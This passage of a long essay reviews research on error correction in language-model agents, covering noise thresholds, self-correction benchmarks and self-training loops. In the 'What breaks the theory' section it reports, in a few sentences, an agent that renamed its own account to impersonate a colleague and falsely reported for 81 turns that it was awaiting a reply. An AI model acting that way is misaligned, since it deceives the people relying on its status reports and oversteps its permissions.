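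Errors are harder to correct in computation than in storage, because a machine combining different bits isn't comparing copies of the same bit, so a mistake in one input can pass through to the output. Von Neumann's first full construction therefore required gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time, although he noted that this figure, unlike 1/6, had no absolute significance. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) separates a "denoising threshold" from a "computation threshold". Likewise, an agent may be able to keep its notes accurate for longer than it can do new work accurately.

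The thresholds also depend on the gates used. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) puts the limit for formulas built from two-input gates at (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majority gates of any size. For a gate that reads five copies, the same calculation gives about 23%. The general principle carries over to language models, though none of these numbers applies to them directly. An unreliable corrector can keep errors in check if it is reliable enough, and how reliable it must be depends on how the whole system works.

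### Repairs that cause new mistakes

Unlike a majority gate, an agent that edits its work can break something else when it makes a repair. A simple hypothetical model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent finds every mistake, and each repair introduces m new mistakes on average, which it must also repair. One original mistake then leads to an average of 1 + m + m² + … repairs, which adds up to 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1.

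| New mistakes per repair (m) | Average repairs per original mistake | Left from 100 mistakes after 10 rounds | Left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | fewer than 1 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 37 |
| 1.01 | no finite average | 110 | 270 |

In each round, the agent repairs every mistake present at the start, and each repair introduces an average of m new ones. At m = 0.9, the agent would clear a document with 100 mistakes after about 1,000 repairs. At m = 0.99, it would need about 10,000, and at m = 1.01 it might never finish.

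Even when m is above 1, correction can still remove every mistake by chance. If the number of new mistakes per repair follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for rare independent events, about 98% of single mistakes still die out at m = 1.01. The other 2% start chains of repairs that never end, so a document with 100 original mistakes has only about a 14% chance of avoiding such a chain.

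The third premise is most plausible under this model, because near m = 1 a small improvement in editing has an enormous effect. Cutting m from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the work to a tenth, whereas cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 saves only about a sixth. So a modest improvement in correction could greatly increase what language models can do if their m is now close to 1, but not if it is well above or below 1. The model can't show what their m is, so finding out takes experiments on how often language models find their own mistakes and how often they damage correct work.

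The threshold would also be hard to notice in practice. If two agents start with 100 mistakes each, after ten rounds the one with m = 0.99 has about 90 left and the one with m = 1.01 has about 110, so they don't look fundamentally different. Most agents run out of money or time long before the gap becomes large.

### Recovering in time

The editing model assumes that an agent has unlimited time to work on a mistake. In real tasks, uncorrected mistakes often do lasting damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe this with a model of three states. A run is clean if it contains no mistakes, contaminated if it contains a mistake, perhaps in the plan or the notes, that the agent can still correct, and failed if it is beyond repair.

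At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r and fails permanently with probability b. Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as illustrative values. With no recovery (r = 0), only about 11% of runs survive 100 steps, and fewer than half of those are clean. With r = 0.25, about 64% survive and most of them are clean.

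Without recovery, every contamination eventually ends in failure. When r is 0.25, recovery is five times as likely as failure at each contaminated step, so only one contamination in six ends in failure. This raises the agent's 50% horizon from about 44 steps to about 153, even though it makes new mistakes as often as before.

Unlike von Neumann's gates, this agent has no threshold beyond which it can run forever. Correction multiplies how long it can be expected to last, but as long as q and b are both above zero, its chance of surviving still decays exponentially with the number of steps. At r = 0.25, only about 1% of runs last 1,000 steps. I think this models most work better than the majority gate does, because most jobs include some mistakes that a worker can't recover from.

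### Deutsch's jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more ambitious argument for sudden change in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that a small improvement to a system sometimes makes it universal, meaning that it can do everything of a certain kind. For example, Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits are enough to write any whole number if each digit's value depends on its position. He makes similar claims about computers, and he thinks such jumps require error correction, because errors would otherwise build up over a long process and ruin the result.

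Deutsch regards people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can understand. He expects AI "to be achieved in a jump to universality", from a much less powerful starting point. If he is right, a system could go from having almost none of the important ability to having all of it in a short time.

Deutsch's account supports the claim about text correction less than it seems to. He doesn't think chatbots are one fix away from thinking, or that a program gets closer to thinking by getting better at imitating people. He argues that the jump requires error correction, but he doesn't say that adding it to a fluent imitator would be enough.

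Critics object that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no one can build, so adding a feature to a real machine never takes it from limited to unlimited. Deutsch's defenders reply that people can make more memory whenever they need it, with pencil and paper if necessary. That seems right about storage, but having room to write down an explanation doesn't make someone able to think of it. The critics also point out that people vary a great deal in what they can explain or follow, so this ability looks more like a matter of degree than a jump.

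Another objection is that formal universality is easy to achieve. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved that a language model can simulate any algorithm if software keeps feeding its output back to it and the text can grow without limit. They found a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 model correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a simple system known to be universal. They made the model always choose its most probable token, so it would apply each rule the same way every time and no errors could accumulate.

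Lewandowski and colleagues then got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, though they had to train separate encoders and decoders to translate the rules into symbols that the random network happened to handle correctly. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not extend what it can compute. An untrained network is therefore already universal in this sense, but it is useless as an assistant. Any jump that matters for autonomous AI has to be in something other than formal universality, such as the ability to work out which procedure a task calls for.

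### What breaks the theory

Voting and majority gates both rely on independent errors. Suppose that on one step in 10,000, a shared misunderstanding leads most attempts to the same wrong answer. Adding votes then only makes that answer more certain to win. However many votes the agent takes, its chance of completing 1,000 steps can't exceed about 90%, and its chance of completing a million is practically zero. When the agent in the earlier example moves the shop's records, all 27 attempts might read "03/04" as 4 March when the shop meant 3 April.

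Without assuming that errors were independent, von Neumann could guarantee only that a gate's error rate would be at most e + 3x, which is larger than the x it started with. Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. On the full puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between attempts or using different models, but neither would help if the mistake were in the strategy itself.

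Correction also can't fix mistakes that nobody detects. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

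Agents noticed that something was wrong in 31% of the runs, but none of their responses fully removed the mistake. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it. These figures make agents look worse than they are, because the sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued. No human has checked the annotations against a second reading. Still, the results show that r in the three-state model covers several abilities, because the agent has to notice the evidence, connect it to the right belief and then give that belief up. An external check such as a software test can supply the first ability, but not necessarily the others.

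Finally, some steps, such as emailing invoices, can't be undone. In the three-state model, suppose the agent became so good at recovery that every contaminated run either recovered or failed on the next step, with b still at 5%. Its horizon would reach about 475 steps, and extending it further would require fewer new mistakes or fewer irreversible ones.

An agent can even do irreversible damage while trying to recover. If a payment service never confirms a request, an agent that tries again may pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. They also cite LIMBO, a benchmark in which duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each request carried a unique label that let the service recognise repeats. This fix is ordinary software and works even if the model gets no better at correcting text.

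## Whether language models can find and fix their own mistakes

The third premise is that a modest improvement would make current models good enough at correction. To correct its own work, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the mistake, replace it with something better, and leave the correct parts unchanged.

When a model reviews its own work, it can change right answers to wrong ones, and this damage is easy to overlook. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and then reviews all its answers, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones.

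| Score before review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Score after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 25 | 62.5% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 96% | 12 | 48 | 92.4% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but it helps a weak model and harms a strong one. Review raises the score only if the fix rate divided by the spoil rate is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that were right at the start. At 90% accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and at 99% accuracy, 99 times the rate. Agents get most of their steps right, so an agent that reviews every step needs a very low rate of false alarms.

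### Early hopes and the first controlled tests

The best-known early method is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). A model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, repeating the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. The method uses three prompts and no training. Examples in the paper include making a conversational reply more engaging and making code more efficient. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the method's average gain across tasks at 20%, but describe its gains in mathematics as modest.

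Such methods rested on the hope, which Irving had expressed, that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that could correct its answer hadn't given the right one to begin with. They had GPT-4 answer 200 grade-school maths problems, review its answers and answer again. Its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on maths, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options often looked plausible, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model towards choosing a different option. GPT-4 Turbo lost points with all three wordings of the request they tried.

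Some earlier papers had reported gains because their software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the review once the model was right. With that help, GPT-4 fixed four of its nine wrong answers on 200 problems, which raised its score to 97.5%. Without the key, it ended with 13 fewer right answers than it started with. GPT-4 could therefore fix a fair share of its mistakes, but it couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

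Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier results. In a writing task with set constraints, Self-Refine had given the model fuller instructions at the feedback stage than at the start. In their rerun, the review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But when they gave full instructions from the start, the first drafts scored 81.8 and the review lowered that to 75.1. The second problem was the extra computation. Having copies of a model debate maths problems raised its score, but when both methods used nine responses, debate reached 83.0% and a simple majority vote reached 88.2%.

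In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on self-correction up to May 2024 and traced the conflicting results to studies' use of answer keys, weak first prompts and vague research questions. For example, whether a model can improve its best answer with no new information is a separate question from whether it can with a search engine. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone worked in general, though it did work on some unusually suitable tasks, such as questions whose answer is a list that the model can check item by item. Large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples) and reliable outside feedback also worked. They thought the bottleneck was producing good feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) still hold in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, that self-correction without outside evidence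 doesn't reliably improve reasoning, though they cite only one paper for this.

Wan and colleagues tried Self-Refine on newer models and counted the answers it fixed separately from those it spoiled. These are their results, as percentages of all problems, on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24.

| Model | First score | Fixed | Spoiled | Score after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
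| GPT-4o mini | 38.8 | 11.2 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 27.6 | 11.2 | 33.7 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 52.0 |

Only GPT-4o improved, and it had the most wrong answers to fix. The last two are reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 turned seven correct answers wrong for each one it fixed, in a game where checking an answer takes three arithmetic operations. When Wan and colleagues had o3-mini check its work against a list of questions, its score fell from 86.7% to zero. That drop looks more like a breakdown in how it presented its answers, so bad judgement may not be the whole explanation.

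### The same mistake in someone else's text

A model may miss a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting identical errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error comes at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have the knowledge to recognize it.

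Tsui measures the gap as a "blind spot", the percentage by which a model's success rate is lower on its own errors than on the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. On problems ranging from trivial questions to advanced mathematics, 14 openly available non-reasoning models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

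Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. DeepSeek-V3's success rate at correcting its own errors rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of R1, the reasoning model built on it. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from under 5% to 79%.

Tsui attributes this to the examples that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. In several widely used collections of such examples, the typical reply contains no words like "Wait" or "Hold on", because people prefer polished answers. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on few replies that include corrections rarely corrects itself. But once the word "Wait" appears in its reply, a correction becomes the plausible continuation. The same tendency to continue text plausibly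 leads a model to add mistakes to a record already full of them.

Every item in this test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model give up a correct answer. Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that this could be a serious drawback.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied how a mistake was labelled. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's working and kept the problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning. In some trials, the statement appeared only in the model's working. In others, they also showed the model an exact copy of the statement, labelled as a user message, tool output or stored memory.

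In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject tested, an outside label increased how often models explicitly rejected the statement by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected a false sum in its own working, but it rejected 87% of the same sums when they carried the memory label. There were only 30 problems per combination, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Drawing attention to the statement wasn't enough. With Qwen2.5 72B, repeating the statement inside the model's working raised the rejection rate by only 7 points. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%.

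But the final answers hardly improved, because the models had often worked out the right answer anyway, without mentioning the false statement. This does no harm in a maths problem, but an agent that works around a false statement without mentioning it leaves it in its notes, where a later step may use it. Relabelling also requires someone to know which statement is false. Chen, Su and colleagues knew because they had inserted it. They describe the technique as a diagnostic tool and say it would need a separate detector in practice.

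### Mistakes that models make by themselves

Planted errors are probably easier for a model to catch than the errors it makes itself. If a researcher adds a false sum to a problem that the model can solve, the model knows enough to spot the mistake. Its own errors occur where its knowledge or attention failed, so checking again with the same knowledge is less likely to help.

Tsui also tested this with mistakes that models had made in maths and factual answers, presenting them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many of the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. Still, if models missed natural errors mainly because the text was their own, changing the apparent author should have helped far more.

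*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes the Error Depth Hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes, such as misreading the question, which self-review tends to miss. Weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix on a second look. If the hypothesis is right, as models become more accurate, their remaining errors become harder to correct.

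Li gave 500 of the harder grade-school maths problems to three models, then asked each to check and correct its wrong solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% |

This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. DeepSeek's 17% is 5 answers out of 30, and its margin of error, from 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' results. The models also classified their own mistakes as arithmetic, logic or misreading. The shares given for DeepSeek (22%, 33% and 44%) are possible with nine errors but not with 30, so the classification may cover only some of the 30.

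The idea is reasonable, and the table shows that a model's success at recognising its mistakes can differ from its success at correcting them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only a tenth of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected nearly three tenths of them, presumably by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's score of 82% may overstate its ability to recognise mistakes, because Li tested recognition only on wrong answers, and a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

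Li also had the models say where the mistake was before trying to fix it. This lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. Li writes that these location hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8. The models generated the hints themselves, so some probably pointed to the wrong step. Chen, Su and colleagues cite work by Tyen and colleagues (2024) in which models could repair an error when told where it was, but couldn't find it unaided. Together, these results suggest that models are worse at locating errors than at repairing them.

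### Training models to correct themselves

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for improving its own answers on a second attempt. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model scored 4.4 percentage points higher on its second attempt than on its first. They describe this as the first significant gain without outside help.

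SCoRe raised the share of wrong answers that the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5%, and cut the share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one from 15.8% to 1.4%. The higher repair rate could have added at most 5 points to the score, since it applies only to wrong answers, while changing fewer right answers to wrong ones added about 14. So the model mostly learned to leave right answers alone. Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on ready-made pairs of wrong and corrected answers. It became nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs it was given, but worse at correcting its own than it had been before the fine-tuning.

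Reasoning models now do much of this routinely. Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's. In a small check by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false statement in every trial, whatever its label. These models correct themselves before they commit to an answer. That may be why R1 gained nothing from the Self-Refine review in the Game of 24, where asking it to look for mistakes again mostly led it to change correct answers.

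Researchers have continued to work on getting models to review their answers. Wan and colleagues list several training methods from 2025, including S²R, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to verify and correct their answers. Their own method needs no training. The model restates the problem as a general template that lists its variables and constraints, then solves it again using the template. Over five sets of puzzles and maths problems, this raised GPT-4o mini's average score from 30% to 54%, but o3-mini's only from 73% to 78% and R1's from 69% to 72%. Some of GPT-4o mini's gain may come from a better description of the problem, as Huang and colleagues found with Self-Refine. The smaller gains for o3-mini and R1, which are reasoning models, are more relevant here because current agents run on reasoning models.

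### Finding the first mistake in a long run

All these tests involve short problems, but an agent may have to search a record of many steps for a mistake that nobody has pointed out. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the TRAVERSE benchmark, described in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, from 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked at a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first step at which each run went wrong, judging by what the agent knew at the time.

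After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that noticed the mistake had usually seen an error message. When nothing had visibly broken, they caught it in about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call these rates "directional" because they come from smaller samples and rely on language models to judge whether an agent had noticed. The rates also leave out about 43% of failed runs, which had no single decisive mistake.

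Noticing a mistake wasn't always enough to complete the task. Agents working at a terminal usually saw that something had gone wrong but completed only 19% of their tasks. Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still completed 72% of their tasks, because failing tests exposed errors the agents had missed.

Rahman and colleagues then gave whole runs to six leading models and asked them to find the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the software tasks, picking the right step in 26.8% of the failed runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on the terminal tasks, with 32.3%. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best scores rose to about half. The blind spot can't explain these results, because the models were reading other agents' work. Stronger models now exist and may do better, but model size made no clear difference among these six.

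They also raised many false alarms. About half of the software runs in the benchmark had failed. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs but also about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failed runs and 17% of the correct ones. An agent that used GPT-5.5 as its reviewer would redo a lot of good work, while one that used Claude Opus 4.6 would miss most of its failures.

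One reason for the difficulty is that a mistake's effects may become visible only much later. In the failed team runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original mistake typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure showed a median of two-thirds of the run later. By then, many later steps rely on the mistake, so they look wrong too, or look right only because they agree with it.

Rahman and colleagues found that training helps models locate mistakes. They trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which every step was labeled correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, so a model can get a respectable score by approving everything. To prevent this, they multiplied Scout's success rate on correct steps by its success rate on incorrect ones, so that a model that approves or rejects every step scores zero. Scout located the first mistake in a run better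 than the far larger models did, and it could still do so in biological analysis, which it had not seen in training.

They also used Scout to choose among several complete attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, this gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, the rate was 84.3%. On a set of 500 software tasks the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. Choosing the best of several finished attempts is easier than repairing one partway through, and it isn't possible when a task can be done only once.

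### An ability released or an ability created

The word "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so if it enables a model to correct a false sum, the model must already have had the ability to do so. Tsui's fine-tuning experiment supports the same conclusion. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections cut its blind spot on maths problems by 76%, although over 98% of the examples weren't about maths. The model seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself more than any new knowledge. Tsui also altered the internal activity of two small models so that they processed their own text more like a user's, and they corrected more of the errors planted in it.

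In these cases, a small change had a large effect, as the third premise requires. But reasoning models already have the habit, so a developer who starts from a current model probably already has most of this gain. The experiments with natural errors also suggest that the ability this unlocks mainly covers slips that a model would recognise in anyone's work.

In correcting mistakes, language models are now weakest at finding an error in a long record without raising false alarms about the rest. Nobody has shown that a prompt can bring out this skill. Scout, a small model, became much better at it after training on fewer than 2,000 labelled runs, a modest number for AI training. The labels contained human judgements about where runs had gone wrong, so the training probably taught Scout something new as well as drawing on what it could already do. The third premise would look much stronger if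 the same training method worked inside an agent during a run. So far, Rahman and colleagues have shown only that it helps an outside reviewer choose among finished attempts.

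## What happens when models train on corrected work

Scout learned to find mistakes by training on labels that people had written. If a model could correct its own work well enough to learn from the corrected version, each improvement might help produce the next, and a small gain in correction could grow into a large one.

In the usual version of this loop, a model attempts problems slightly harder than those it can solve reliably. A filter discards or repairs the attempts that look wrong, and the developers train the model on what remains. The improved model then repeats the process on harder problems.

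After the first round, nobody supplies correct answers, so the model learns any mistake that gets past the filter. Suppose each round produces 50,000 training examples, 100 new mistakes get past the filter in every round, and each wrong example from the previous round leads to k more that also get past it.

| Wrong examples caused by each earlier one (k) | Wrong after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
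|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 194 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 410 | 651 | 958 |
| 1.1 | 611 | 1,594 | 16,449 |
| 1.5 | 1,319 | 11,333 | all 50,000 |

At k = 0.9, the number of wrong examples levels off at 1,000, or 2% of the data. At k = 1.1, a third of the data is wrong by round 30 and the share is still rising. A better filter lowers k. If k would be 1.5 without a filter, one that catches half of the wrong answers lowers it to 0.75, and the loop can continue. As with repairs that cause new mistakes, small improvements matter most when k is close to 1.

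### From 6 digits to 29

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) describes an early success, a method called SECToR that was tested on addition. Zhang and Parkes first trained a 582-million-parameter language model on correct sums of up to 6 digits. The model learned a fast method, which gives the answer immediately, and a slow method, which adds the last digits and leaves a shorter sum to solve. The slow method worked much better on numbers longer than any in the training data.

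From 7 digits on, the model produced its own training examples. It used the slow method to shorten a sum and the fast method to guess the rest, then trained on the results until it could answer sums of that length immediately. It then moved on to sums one digit longer.

Two checks kept most mistakes out of the training data. The model shortened each sum up to five times, produced a full answer each time, and used the majority answer. A mistake in the fourth shortening could not affect the first three answers. The model also solved each sum with the two numbers swapped, and the software discarded the example if the answers differed.

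Earlier attempts at self-training had stalled within a few rounds because each version of a model learned and amplified the mistakes of the last, a problem Zhang and Parkes call "error avalanching". Their loop lasted 22 rounds before accumulated errors stopped it at 29 digits. The final model correctly answered at least 98% of sums up to that length without showing any working. Its accuracy was 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and zero from 35 onwards.

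The checks therefore delayed the avalanche but did not prevent it. Addition suits such checks unusually well, because swapping the numbers gives a second problem with the same answer. Few office tasks have a similar built-in check. Zhang and Parkes say their result is far from showing that models can teach themselves in general.

### How much error the loop tolerates

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) ran the loop on much smaller networks, with 14 million parameters, and varied the filter. When the network wrote numbers backwards, which makes carrying easier, it progressed from 16-digit to 100-digit sums without a filter. With numbers in the normal order, it started from 10-digit sums and its performance collapsed within ten rounds. Its wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded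 answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. The network then stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits.

Multiplication needed a better filter, because a network that had learned to multiply five-digit numbers got only 13.7% of six-digit problems right after seven rounds of training on its own unfiltered answers. The researchers trained five copies from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed. On problems with one five-digit and one six-digit number, this raised the accuracy of the training data from 31% to 93.3%. Adding the length filter gave nearly perfect results up to nine digits. Generating five times as much unfiltered training data made the results worse.

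These comparisons are good evidence that the quality of correction can determine whether the loop improves or worsens performance. They also show that the corrector need not be sophisticated. On a maze task, agreement among three copies of the model worked about as well as a program that checked every move.

Lee and colleagues also deliberately added errors at round 5 or round 20 of backwards addition, then ran five more rounds. The network tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy fell sharply. That level was higher at round 20 than at round 5. In a related test, they replaced up to 80% of the newest answers with random numbers of the right length, and the network still performed well.

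The loop is less robust than that 80% figure suggests. A network can learn from right answers mixed with random wrong ones because only the right answers follow a pattern. Errors that resembled the network's usual mistakes, such as missing digits or digits off by one, did more harm than random errors. Training on the network's own answers also gave worse results than training on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. Shared errors are a problem for this loop, as they are for voting.

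Mistakes that entered the training data tended to stay. When the network trained on 19-digit sums it had got wrong, its accuracy on those sums fell further with each round. It seems to have memorised the wrong answers as exceptions, because it kept improving on longer sums. Memorising wrong sums does little harm, since no single sum matters much, but a model that had memorised a false belief about how a payment system works could repeat the same costly mistake indefinitely.

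### Building hard problems from easy ones

When a model can't yet solve a whole problem, it can also get training answers by solving the parts and having software join the results. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works. A joined answer can be wrong because a part is wrong or because the parts don't combine correctly. If those two error rates add up to less than the model's error rate on the whole problem, the joined answers make better training data than the model's direct attempts.

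In one task, a small network learned to find routes through a single room, then trained on routes through up to 13 connected rooms. Its final accuracy depended heavily on how well it had learned single rooms. A network that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. Compounding errors explain much of the difference. If errors in different rooms are independent, a route joined from 13 single-room answers will be right 92% of the time for the stronger network and 5% for the weaker one.

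This result supports the third premise, but only for models that are already close to perfect accuracy on the easy problems. For those models, a difference of a few points can determine how far the loop goes. A model well short of that level gets little from the loop, so it must first improve in some other way.

For addition problems, the software joined the sums of separate blocks of digits. Even when each block's sum was correct, the joined answer was wrong whenever a digit carried from one block to the next. Training on these answers eventually made the network worse. Discarding the affected problems fixed this, and the network even learned to solve problems of the kind the researchers had discarded.

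Filtering did not close a different gap. The network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. To produce an answer, the software joined two shorter strings and took the longer of their longest runs. Joining 01111 to 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but this rule gives four. Filtering removed such wrong answers without supplying right ones, so the network had no examples of runs that grew across a join. Its accuracy was high overall but almost zero when a run was three symbols longer than any in the parts.

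Shin and colleagues also used joined answers to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. One task required applying five operations in a row to a piece of text. A network trained by reinforcement learning alone never produced a right answer, so it never received a reward. A network first trained briefly on joined answers, only 77% of which were right, improved steadily. In a Python programming task where reinforcement learning already worked, the same preparation roughly halved the amount of text the model had to generate to reach about 55% accuracy. A small, imperfect addition to training can therefore have a large effect when it takes a model from no successes to a few.

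### Two similar models, one of which improved

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, ran the most direct test of whether one small component can unlock a wider gain. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, using the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

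Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches even before the training, and its scores rose sharply as it did both more often. Llama rarely did either. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, also seldom backtracked, so greater size alone was not enough to produce the habit.

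The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that included checking and backtracking, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Solutions that included these steps but had wrong final answers worked just as well. When the working was left empty or replaced with meaningless filler, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so the benefit did not come merely from writing more.

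Wrong examples could help because a program checked every answer during reinforcement learning and rewarded the right ones. The examples only had to get Llama to try another approach when one failed. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes shows it in a successful attempt. Without the examples, Llama almost never backtracked, so the training had little backtracking to strengthen.

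This strongly supports the idea that a small missing habit can hold back a much larger gain. However, the gain was in how much Llama could learn from further training, which needed a program that could check every answer. All the main sets of examples included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking alone would have been enough.

The experiment also doesn't show how far the gain extends beyond Countdown, because Llama's examples, training and test all came from that game. To make the preparation less specific, Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rich in these habits, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text). Llama again caught up with Qwen, while similar text without the habits helped little. But the test was still Countdown, and the researchers left open which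 habits would matter in programming, other games or creative writing.

### Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections

Authors delete their mistakes, so finished writing rarely shows a mistake followed by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested what happens when pretraining includes such corrections. They used computer-generated maths problems in which each quantity depends on others. The most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the quantities it depends on. The researchers inserted mistakes of this kind into correct solutions, each followed by a marker for going back and then the right step.

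On one set of especially hard problems, a model pretrained on perfect solutions scored 78%. A model pretrained on solutions with a 50% chance of a false start at each step scored about 94%, although it saw the same amount of text and therefore fewer problems. It did not learn to make mistakes half the time, because there were many possible false starts and each was rare, so a correct step usually remained the most probable continuation.

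Adding this skill after pretraining was much harder. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on perfect solutions and fine-tuned a small share of its parameters on the same kind of corrected mistakes, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. Training all the parameters worked, but it took at least as much compute as including the corrections from the start.

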